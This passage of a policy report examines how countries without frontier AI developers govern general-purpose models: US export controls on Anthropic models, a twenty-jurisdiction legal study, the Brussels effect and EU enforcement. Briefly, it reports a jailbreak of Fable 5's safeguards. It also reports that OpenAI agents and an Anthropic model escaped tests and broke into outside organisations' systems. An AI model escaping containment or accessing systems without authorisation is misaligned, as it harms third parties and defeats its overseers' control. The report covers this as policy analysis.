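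Critics of imported safeguards often add that the safeguards work less well in languages other than English. Anthropic did not report its figures by language, so they cannot show whether this is true. A regulator in Jakarta would need the success rate for requests in Indonesian, and for the kinds of fraud or cyberattack common in Indonesia, before relying on the 99% figure.

Foreign companies also have to adapt to American law. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if the person is in the United States. Greenberg Traurig therefore advised companies to identify which employees are foreign nationals and which tools could send requests to the two models. These tools can be hard to find because many products call an AI model through an API (a connection between programs) without a user's involvement, and some switch to the newest model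 automatically. A Spanish bank using such a product could suddenly lose a service because of an American order that Spanish officials did not help write.

An ally's companies can also lose access for political reasons. Semafor reports that US officials worried Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea belongs to nearly every body that writes international AI rules, but membership did not give it control over how US officials assessed a Korean company.

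### Do export controls suit software?

Reddie argues that export controls fit hosted AI models poorly. The law is designed for items that move from one country to another, such as machine tools and chips. When a user in Lagos sends Anthropic's model a question and receives an answer, the model stays on servers abroad, so the user gets the use of a capability but not the model itself. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce Department advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 stated that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

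A separate objection is that software is easy to copy. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that controls on intangible goods have fared far worse than controls on physical ones. One example is PGP, an encryption program that the US government tried to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. *From PGP to Mythos* recounts that PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, responded by publishing the source code as a printed book.

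The comparison with PGP is weaker than it looks, because anyone with the book could type in the program and run it, whereas a Fable 5 user never possesses the model. Anthropic ended access worldwide on the day the order arrived. Tech Policy Press also points out that export law has long covered software and source code, so the idea of controlling something intangible was not new. The order worked well for cutting people off but badly for separating foreigners from Americans.

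It is more doubtful that the restriction kept a dangerous capability from adversaries. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the one demonstration of an attack, as did GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, although US government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong. The comparison also covers only what Amazon found. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so restricting that model could still have denied attackers some capability.

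It is unfortunate for countries without a frontier developer that export controls are most effective against customers who rely on a hosted American model, many of them in allied countries, and least effective against an adversary who has downloaded a Chinese one.

### The benefits of safety work done elsewhere

Dependent countries also gain from free-riding, because they receive much of the benefit of testing and securing frontier models without paying for this expensive work. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. When Anthropic improved the classifier, customers in countries that had contributed nothing also received the improvement.

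Project Glasswing is a larger example. According to Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*, its first partners, about 50 mostly American organisations, had found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses by late May. Anthropic then opened the programme to groups from more than 15 countries, most of which run software that millions of other organisations use. If a partner repairs a flaw in a widely used web browser, people in Malawi who use that browser are safer too.

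That benefit has limits. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the update, which may take longer where computers are old or internet connections are poor. Glasswing's partners also have little reason to examine software that only one country uses, such as a tax system written for the Malawian government. Malawian officials would need access to a capable model to examine it themselves.

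The free-riding argument also assumes that safety work flows from developer states to everyone else, which is only partly true. In April the UK's institute reported that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Americans could use that information as easily as anyone else. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by TNW, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Chatham House concludes that restricting foreign institutes' access weakens the evidence that all governments would need in a shared crisis. If that is right, the United States also weakens its own evidence when it excludes them.

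### Other suppliers and open-weight models

A country with no frontier developer can choose among several foreign ones, but the American ones all answer to the same government. If Anthropic withdraws a model, a hospital can switch to one from OpenAI or Google, but that model may be restricted too. On the day the Commerce Department approved the partial release of Mythos 5, OpenAI, at the US government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. A customer that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI to get the best available model would have faced this second restriction.

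Open-weight models offer more independence. Their developers publish the weights (the model's parameters), so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Neither the developer nor its government can switch off that copy. The user's data can stay in the country, whereas Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A national safety institute can test an open-weight model for as long as it likes without asking permission, and local researchers can train it further on their own languages.

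Many leading open-weight models are Chinese. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Other regions are developing their own models, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries in this direction.

Running a large model still requires hardware. Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. A user would need at least thirteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model, and more to serve many people at once. Using only some of the parameters for each token reduces computation but not memory, because all of them must be available. Many countries would have to rent the chips from a foreign cloud company or buy them from abroad,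 and the United States already restricts exports of the most advanced ones. Smaller models need fewer chips but are usually less capable.

Whoever downloads a model and runs it also becomes responsible for its safety. Anthropic could give every Fable 5 user the new classifier at once because it runs the model itself. With an open-weight model, each operator has to install its own filters and watch for misuse. A criminal can leave the filters out or retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. No company sees how people use the copies, so a government may have even less information about incidents than it would get from an American developer.

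A country that adopts a Chinese model still cannot inspect how the company trained it. In the Lords debate, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, argued that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models either. Testing can reduce the risk of hidden flaws but cannot rule them out. Future access is also uncertain, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on commercial companies to keep publishing their weights. If they stopped, a downloaded copy would still work, but it would fall further behind with each new release. Even the newest Chinese models have tended to trail the best American ones by some months. That delay may not matter to a ministry translating documents, but it matters a great deal to a security team whose attackers have newer models.

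## What rules have these countries made for themselves?

Most governments without a frontier developer have published rules or guidance on general-purpose AI. Few of these documents are binding, and outside the EU and South Korea hardly any binding rules apply to the companies that build the models. The most detailed evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who read the legal texts of twenty jurisdictions provision by provision.

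### What the study counted

The sample covers the EU; France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK in Europe; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Brazil, Chile, Peru and Canada in the Americas; Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the Middle East; and India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia in the Asia-Pacific. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They kept documents that defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or that contained provisions aimed at risks specific to such models. This left 101 documents, including statutes, national strategies and bills that had not passed.

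From these documents the researchers extracted 382 provisions in four areas:

- assessing risks serious enough to disrupt a whole sector or lead to a serious incident;
- evaluating models and systems, and verifying claims about them;
- prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and monitoring for breaches;
- reporting serious incidents to an authority.

The study also records a "confirmed absence" when a researcher had searched every type of source for a country, an outside expert had reviewed the results and nothing had turned up in one of the four areas. Most trackers of AI policy list only what exists, so a reader cannot tell whether a blank means that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. A confirmed absence is still weaker evidence than a provision, because a better search might find something. The dataset contains 205 confirmed absences, but twenty jurisdictions and four areas give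 only 80 combinations, so some countries must have several entries for the same area. The number of countries without a rule is therefore more informative than the total.

### How much of it is binding

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in hard law. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea 8, and the other sixteen jurisdictions have 21 between them. The 22% figure overstates the share that imposes obligations, because it includes every provision in a binding document, and some of those set up an institution without obliging anyone to do anything.

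Schwab and colleagues report that ten jurisdictions have no binding provision in force. Seven have no hard law on general-purpose AI: Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland. France and Germany have none of their own, although the AI Act applies directly in both. The tenth appears to be the UAE, whose only binding provisions apply inside a financial free zone in Dubai.

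Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, but that total counts EU law three times, for the EU, France and Germany, and includes documents without legal force. Kenya, for example, covers all four areas but has no binding rule in any of them. Only the EU, the UK, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in every area, and Brazil does so only because three of its four provisions on incident reporting come from a bill that has not passed.

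Binding documents tend to be vague about which technology they cover. Fifteen of the twenty in the sample don't define general-purpose AI or any type of it, while nearly half of the non-binding documents do. Only the EU and South Korea base duties on a property of the model itself, such as its training compute. Elsewhere, duties usually depend on who is using a system and for what.

### Who assesses and tests the models

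Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing serious risks. In 46% of these provisions, the duty falls on a public authority rather than a company. The UK has ten such provisions, including a commitment by its competition authority to monitor partnerships between AI companies. No provision that makes an authority the assessor applies specifically to the period before a model's release. Four jurisdictions have put risk assessment into hard law, but only the EU's and South Korea's rules apply to developers. Australia's apply to suppliers of online services, and Brazil's apply to courts and to people who distribute campaign material.

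Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority. A company could therefore assess the risks properly, find a serious danger and have no duty to tell anyone with the power to act on it.

Evaluation is covered by more provisions, 136 across sixteen jurisdictions, but only six of the provisions are in hard law. Ninety involve self-assessment, and thirty allow or require an independent evaluator. Most name a type of test without defining a passing result. Only two, one in the EU's Code of Practice and one in the British AI Security Institute's published approach, mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. This test is the most relevant to whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

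Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can order a developer to act on a finding. Its powers over model developers began three days after the study closed. Governments set up the other bodies to measure and advise. The British institute, for example, has no statutory mandate and can only advise, as the release of Fable 5 showed.

Other institutions in these countries have the power to compel, but rarely over model developers. A financial regulator, for example, can discipline a bank that uses a model carelessly. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified, 48% have enforcement powers, and about four in five existed before they took on any role in AI. Of the 31 bodies that governments created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the AI Office, two Emirati bodies and a Kenyan commissioner's office that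 exists only in a bill. The expertise is therefore mostly in one set of institutions and the legal power in another, and no rule requires the institutions with legal power to act on what the expert ones discover.

### Does South Korea require developers to evaluate models?

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. They state in their abstract that none does, but in their section on evaluation they list Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act as imposing such a duty, along with Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

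The Korean statute appears to distinguish between testing that the government supports and measures that companies must take. In the English version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which includes the amendments of January 2026, Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", and the next two articles are headed "Obligation to ensure AI transparency" and "Obligation to ensure AI safety".

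Two legal analyses support this reading. In *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), by the law firm Shin & Kim, a table of companies' duties starts at Article 31, and certification is mentioned only as an advantage when selling to the government. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists the breaches that the ministry can investigate, which concern the labelling of AI output, safety measures for models above the compute threshold, and "high-impact" systems. Failure to obtain certification is not among them. A heading cannot settle the meaning of every clause, but a provision whose breach the ministry can neither investigate nor punish is not comparable to Article 55.

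If this is an error, it matters a good deal for the main result. Without Article 30, only one binding provision in the sample, the EU's, requires a developer to evaluate its own model. The total of 85 binding provisions would not change, because Article 30 is still part of a statute.

In practice, South Korea's law is closer to the EU's than this suggests. Its risk-management duties in Article 32 would be hard to fulfil without testing, but neither analysis of the Korean Act mentions a required method, such as the adversarial testing that the AI Act specifies. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) defines high-impact systems by their uses, such as medical care and loan decisions. For these systems, South Korea relies partly on incentives. Companies need only "endeavor" to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, but public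 agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed in this way.

### Incident reporting

To be enforceable, a duty to report incidents needs an authority to receive the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own: Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the UAE. French and German companies do, however, have reporting duties under EU law.

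The other ten have 27 provisions between them, and most are incomplete. Nineteen set no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in EU law, and the third is in a Brazilian resolution that applies to courts. No developer outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious incidents under the rules in this sample, which leaves out California.

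Several governments collect reports about AI through channels they built for other purposes. India's computer emergency response team already required organisations to report certain cyber incidents within six hours, and it now lists AI-assisted attacks among them. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to report when they suspect someone of using generative AI or a deepfake for fraud. These channels work immediately because firms already know them and the authorities already have power over the firms. But the old reporting triggers still apply, so if a bank's AI adviser gave thousands of customers ruinous advice without leaking data, interrupting a service or moving suspicious money, these channels might receive no report.

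South Korea's Framework Act covers AI in every sector, but the country's only provision for reporting AI incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Under the guidelines, companies should tell their financial supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has occurred or may occur. The guidelines go further than the EU AI Act by covering incidents that have not yet happened, but they set no penalty and do not apply to the company that built the model. A draft notice under the Framework Act, out for consultation in the summer of 2026, may partly close this gap for the largest models.

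Two Indian proposals deliberately leave out penalties. The national guidelines envisage an incident database without penalties for those who report, and a central bank committee recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage timely disclosure". The reasoning is sound if firms would otherwise hide their mistakes, but less convincing for a firm that would never volunteer damaging information. The study contains no data on how many reports either approach produces.

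None of the 27 provisions requires anyone to combine reports from different developers. If the same fault in five companies' models caused a few injuries per company, every company could report correctly and no authority would have to notice the pattern.

### Legal designs that recur

Schwab and colleagues identify six ways in which these jurisdictions combine binding and non-binding rules.

| Design | Clearest examples | Binding rules of their own |
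|---|---|---|
| One horizontal AI statute, with detailed rules beneath it | South Korea | 8 provisions in the Framework Act and its decree |
| Binding rules inherited from the EU | France, Germany | None |
| Many separate documents and no horizontal statute | UK | 12 provisions in two statutes on other subjects |
| A national strategy, with a horizontal bill pending | Kenya, and Brazil in part | None in Kenya; 18 provisions in Brazil's court, election and criminal rules |
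| Statutes for particular sectors and guidance for everything else | Taiwan | Two sectoral statutes |
| A bill and nothing else | Chile, Nigeria | None |

**Brazil** has more binding provisions than any other country in the sample, and it adopted them without passing its AI bill. The National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, issued a resolution in March 2025 on how courts may use AI. Courts must assess the risks of the systems they adopt, have the assessments audited and report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. The council can order a court to correct its practices. A 2026 resolution from the electoral authority covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Both institutions could act without new legislation because they already had authority over the people concerned. Neither resolution places a duty on model developers.

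Brazil's Bill 2338, introduced in May 2023, would require developers to assess risks, evaluate their systems and report serious incidents, but it leaves the reporting deadline to be decided later. The bill was still in committee on 30 July 2026.

**Kenya** has proposed many AI rules but has no binding AI law. Its 2025 strategy promises a channel for reporting incidents, which the government has not yet set up. The Artificial Intelligence Bill of February 2026 would require developers to assess serious risks, let a regulator accredit independent AI auditors and create a commissioner's office with enforcement powers. The bill was in committee at the end of July.

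So were bills in Nigeria and Chile. Two Chilean experts whom the researchers consulted expected Chile's 2024 bill to go no further in its present form, noting that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. One added that universities, companies and civil society groups had opposed the government's revised text at public hearings.

Schwab and colleagues describe these four bills as the only ones outside the EU that would bind developers on risk assessment, evaluation and incident reporting together. But their own records show all three requirements only in Brazil's bill. They found no reporting provision in Chile or Nigeria, and Kenya's is in its strategy rather than its bill. They also observe that some countries with small AI industries have drafted the strictest rules, while richer ones prefer voluntary measures, and ask whether rules are generally stricter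 where the industry is smaller. South Korea is an exception, with a strong industry and a binding statute. Drafting a strict bill is also far easier than passing or enforcing one, so the pattern may be weak evidence of what these countries will eventually require.

**Japan** is the opposite case, with rules that are weak in legal form but apparently strong in practice. Its 2025 law promoting AI contains no fines, and the study records no hard law on general-purpose AI there. All 25 Japanese provisions come from guidance and a strategy. Yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". As an example, the expert cited ministry guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds. It did not name the target, but everyone understood who was meant.

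Some of this guidance gets its force from government purchasing. Under a June 2026 guideline, ministries buying generative AI use check sheets that require suppliers to test and verify a system before release and verify it again after a major model update. A company that refuses doesn't break the law, but it cannot win the contract. The evidence that this puts real pressure on companies is plausible but rests heavily on one anonymous interview. A Japanese firm that depends on its ministry's goodwill has more reason to comply than an American developer that sells little to the Japanese state.

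The **UK** has sixteen relevant documents and 44 provisions, nearly the most of any country. Its twelve binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model as such. The other provisions are mainly guidance, much of it about what the government itself will monitor or test. The British documents call for firms to have procedures for reporting incidents, but don't call for them to report any.

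**South Africa** has no provision in any of the four areas. The government withdrew its Draft National AI Policy in April 2026, before adopting it, and no other document met the study's test. General laws, such as those on data protection and fraud, still apply when someone uses AI. Kenya has provisions in all four areas, but an American developer has no binding duty in these areas under either country's rules.

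### The African Union strategy and the ASEAN guide

The study leaves out non-binding documents from international organisations, so its 101 documents include neither the African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy nor ASEAN's 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics.

The African Union addresses its strategy mainly to governments, asking member states to adopt national strategies and laws, develop skills and infrastructure, and cooperate with one another. Many of the issues in the strategy, such as unemployment, fall outside the study's four areas. The African Union depends on its members to carry out the strategy, and the three in the sample have made very different amounts of progress. Kenya has a strategy and a bill, Nigeria has a bill, and South Africa has withdrawn its draft.

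ASEAN wrote its guide more directly for companies that design and deploy AI. The guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and security, and advises companies on matters such as how much human control a system needs. ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI in 2025. Both documents are voluntary. The guide suits a region whose governments disagree about how far to regulate, and it gives ministries with few specialists a starting point. Singapore, the only ASEAN member in the study, had already developed more detailed guidance, including a toolkit for testing AI systems.

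Neither regional document sets a compute threshold or requires developers to test models or report incidents, and so far neither has given any government new powers over developers. The documents may help neighbouring countries use the same terms, which would make later laws easier to align.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read. The sample does not represent all countries without a frontier developer, so the 22% figure applies only to these twenty. The sample includes only three African countries, all large by regional standards, and no low-income countries. Countries outside the sample probably have fewer rules, but the study cannot show this.

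The categories also favour the EU. Schwab and colleagues built them from the AI Act, OECD definitions and the Hiroshima Process, and they acknowledge that the EU's full coverage partly reflects this choice. To reduce this bias, they accepted less severe risks than the AI Act does and included rules that mention only generative AI. They also repeated the main analysis without twelve documents that qualified solely because they defined AI by its output, and found the same pattern. This test does not account for subjects outside the four areas, such as access to computing power or support for local languages, which many governments consider more urgent than catastrophic risk.

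Researchers prepared 116 of the 587 entries by hand. For the other 471, about 80%, Anthropic's Claude found possible provisions and proposed how to classify them, and a researcher then checked each one against the original text. The team had no strong readers of Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean, so it used machine translation, had models translate the text back to reveal discrepancies, and consulted experts where necessary. The apparent mistake over Article 30 concerns a Korean text, although a researcher could have made it without a model. Outsiders can check the published lists of documents, public bodies and definitions, but they have to request the individual provisions.

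The working paper has other signs of haste. Its summary table lists Taiwan as having provisions on evaluation, but according to the text it has none. Its analysis treats the Brazilian court resolution as hard law, but its reference list labels it soft law. Most provisions would still be non-binding if a dozen entries were reclassified, so these inconsistencies do not undermine that finding. They matter more for claims that depend on a single provision, such as how many countries have binding evaluation requirements for developers.

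The study's most important limit is that it records what documents require, not what anyone does. In Japan, for example, practice seems stricter than the law. In Chile, an expert reported that chatbots on shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI after a consumer agency merely recommended it. The UAE central bank's guidance on AI is formally soft law, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. The study could just as easily overstate how strictly a country regulates AI, because it counts a binding rule in full even if nobody enforces it. It counts all eight of South Korea's binding provisions this way, although the government has promised companies at least a year without fines.

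## Can a country influence developers it does not host?

A government can set conditions for selling AI in its market, wherever the seller is based. Such conditions sometimes change what a company does worldwide, which is called the Brussels effect. Analysts disagree about whether the effect extends to frontier models, and the EU only recently gained the powers needed to test this.

### How EU rules spread abroad

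The legal scholar Anu Bradford proposed the theory of the Brussels effect to explain why businesses often follow EU rules, as *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* recounts. The process starts when the EU adopts a stricter rule than other large markets. A foreign company that wants European customers has to comply for its European sales, then decide whether to make a separate European version or apply the EU rule to everything it sells. If a single version is cheaper, a customer in Brazil gets a product built to European rules even though Brazil has passed no such law.

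Suppose a developer makes a profit of $3 billion a year in the EU. Following a new EU rule worldwide would cost it $200 million a year, and running a separate European version would cost $500 million. The developer would follow the rule worldwide. If the separate version cost only $50 million, the developer would choose that, and the rule would have no effect outside Europe. If the developer's EU profit were only $10 million a year, it would leave.

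The theory's conditions follow from this comparison. The market must be large enough that leaving costs more than complying. The regulator needs the staff and legal powers to catch violations, or the company could save money by ignoring the rule. The rule must be stricter than those of the company's other main markets, because a company that makes one version builds it to the strictest rule. It should protect people who cannot easily move, such as European consumers, rather than investors, who might take their money elsewhere. Finally, it must be expensive to make different versions of the product for different markets.

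Companies can also try to escape a rule without giving up their customers. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the "fair use" defence protected it, and so avoided liability under EU copyright law even though Europeans could use the service. The AI Act makes this harder because it applies regardless of where the company trained the model. Competition law offers a precedent, since the EU and the United States each prosecute foreign cartels that raise prices in its market.

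EU rules can spread when companies apply them worldwide or when other governments copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted that parts of the proposed AI Act would spread in both ways. They thought large American technology companies were particularly likely to change their "high-risk" systems worldwide. The EU has since postponed its rules on those systems until at least December 2027, so the prediction about these companies remains untested.

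Few governments have copied the Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the main exception and finds similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Analysts CEPA cites doubt that Peru can enforce its laws, which supports Okolo and Raji's concern about copied rules.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that "experimentalist governance" describes the EU AI Act's influence better than the "Brussels effect" does. In that model, regulators try different rules and revise them as they learn from one another. South Korea's law fits this description quite well, since it uses a compute threshold, as the EU does, but sets it higher and adds further conditions.

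### Can a developer keep one model and vary the paperwork?

The dispute over AI is mainly about whether it is expensive to vary a model by market. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Christoph argued in 2026 that companies rebuilt the systems they used to collect, store and process personal data to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They then had no financial reason to maintain a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying risk assessments and disclosures. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because regulators may eventually require changes to the models themselves. Even then, the EU would have to specify its requirements early enough to influence how developers work.

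According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice all apply to the model. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

Both arguments are partly right, because some safety work is much easier to confine to Europe than the rest. A test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen gives the same result for every market, so the developer needs to run it only once. If the developer then retrains the model, customers everywhere get the safer version unless the company pays to run two. Protection against theft is also hard to confine to one market, since a thief needs only one copy of the parameters. But a developer can vary the filters around a model fairly cheaply, as Anthropic did when it released one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos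 5. It can also send a safety report only to Brussels, so Kenya might get a safer model without learning what the tests found.

Companies' behavior partly supports Iradukunda. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that serving a different model in each region often takes too much computing power, and that Anthropic has already made changes worldwide to comply with EU rules. It also warns that developers may delay or withhold products in Europe. Anthropic also applied the stricter filter it introduced after the June access order to users everywhere, but the United States, which negotiated that filter, hosts the developer.

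The fact that developers apply a safety measure worldwide does not prove that the EU caused it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and California now requires large developers to have one. Better evidence would be a costly measure that only the EU required but developers adopted everywhere.

### What the EU can now enforce

The Commission has had enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the main ones:

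- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order corrective measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing a model.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has also opened a complaints channel for the public, another for firms that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. Without these channels, the AI Office may not hear of a problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act.

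The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An older comparison in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer) gives planned funding of €46.5 million for the AI Office and €116 million for the UK's purely advisory institute. Iradukunda worries that this shortage of resources will leave companies to decide how to implement the Code.

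### The first cases: OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests last summer. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

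On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

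The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, since both happened during testing. If they are right, a developer could run dangerous tests on an unreleased model without breaching the Act, even if the model attacked a European company. The developer might still be liable under other laws, such as those on computer misuse.

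People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption's wording is also open to dispute. It ends when a model reaches the market, so it may not protect later tests of that model. It also excludes testing "in real world conditions", although a test that reaches real systems by accident may not count as that. If Andrš is right that the Act can cover models a company uses only internally, the exemption would be narrower still.

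So far, these cases show that the EU can get foreign developers to answer its questions, but not that it can make them change how they train or test models. A fine would be better evidence of that power, especially if the developer then changed its practices worldwide.

### The case for governing deployment instead

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers should stop trying to regulate how others build models. He includes laws that only set conditions for market entry if a company must change how it develops a model to keep an important market.

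Leicht is less critical of the EU's rules on general-purpose models than of the rest of the AI Act, and calls the Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool". But when a requirement becomes expensive, a frontier developer can ask the US government for help and use its own economic weight, so the EU can enforce the requirements that companies hardly mind but probably not the burdensome ones. Leicht also doubts that the EU's transparency rules add enough to California's to justify the effort.

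Leicht argues that the politics have changed since the GDPR. Rules with effects abroad work best when specialists negotiate them with little public attention and companies adapt before opposition forms. But the US government now watches closely for foreign rules that bind American technology companies, and European governments fear retaliation. Leicht expects this to continue even under a Democratic president.

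Leicht adds that the attempt does harm. American opponents of AI regulation can portray safety rules as a European import. A government that uses its limited influence over Washington to make AI safer for the whole world has less left for its own interests, and the advocates who urged this lose credibility at home.

Leicht would rather have these governments prepare for the effects of AI. Criminals may use it against rich populations whose governments have been slow to improve their defences. A government that cannot control the models can still pay for better cybersecurity and other protective technology. AI could also move income from local workers to American companies, and a country that does not host those companies would find it hard to tax the gains and compensate the workers. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in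 adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Leicht does not rule out future influence over development, but thinks it would require a much stronger economic position. Reed reports a more ambitious proposal from Leicht, for a group of allied democracies to build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. If it succeeded, at least one of them would host a frontier developer.

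### Replies to Leicht

Schwab and colleagues respond that most of the countries they studied have already made the change Leicht recommends. The great majority of these countries' rules concern how public bodies buy and use AI, what online platforms carry and what banks rely on. The 127 prohibitions the study found follow the same pattern, addressing what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

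This evidence shows that Leicht's criticism of development rules applies to few governments' laws, chiefly those of the EU. That narrows the disagreement, but a study of legal texts cannot show whether the EU's approach works. The study also does not cover many of Leicht's recommendations, such as spending on cyber defence.

Hacker and colleagues explain why deployment is easier to regulate. Firms that adapt models for local customers are within reach of local courts. There are usually many such firms, so no single one has much power over the regulator, and those that follow the rules have a reason to complain about competitors that do not. But Hacker and colleagues point out that firms using a model cannot control every risk it creates. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends largely on its training data and safety training. A country can punish people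 who make such images, but the developer is better placed to prevent them.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a harder case for Leicht. The agents escaped from the developers' own tests, before any hospital or bank was involved, so rules on deployment would not have prevented the attacks. Leicht would recommend better-defended networks, which might have prevented them, but defenders would then have to make up for a developer's mistake.

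Leicht's political prediction is still unresolved. The essay appeared before the Commission's powers took effect, and requests for information are not yet the burdensome enforcement that Leicht considers unrealistic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* notes that American companies already cooperate with EU enforcement on data portability and interoperability, but those subjects matter less to Washington than frontier AI. The American response would be a much better test if the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model.

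### Other ways to put pressure on developers

Countries with smaller markets than the EU's have other means of influence, and several do not require a new AI law.

| Means | Countries best placed to use it | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on public purchasing | Those with large public budgets, such as Japan and the UK | Supply the evidence, sell through a local firm or give up the contract |
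| Financial supervision | Any country with well-supervised banks | Give banks the documents they need or lose them as customers |
| Control of chip-making inputs | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Keep using its existing chips and ask its government to retaliate |
| Joint purchasing | Groups of smaller countries, such as ASEAN or the African Union | Comply, leave every member's market or offer one member a better deal |
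| Incident data for the EU AI Office | Any country that collects incident reports | Dispute the evidence, or fix the problem only in the EU |

Public purchasing lets a government demand evidence without regulating anyone. Japan's 2026 guideline specifies what evidence a supplier must produce, wherever the model was built. Leicht contrasts such conditions with those that favour domestic suppliers, and considers the latter a first step towards harmful protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found no preference for domestic suppliers in their sample.

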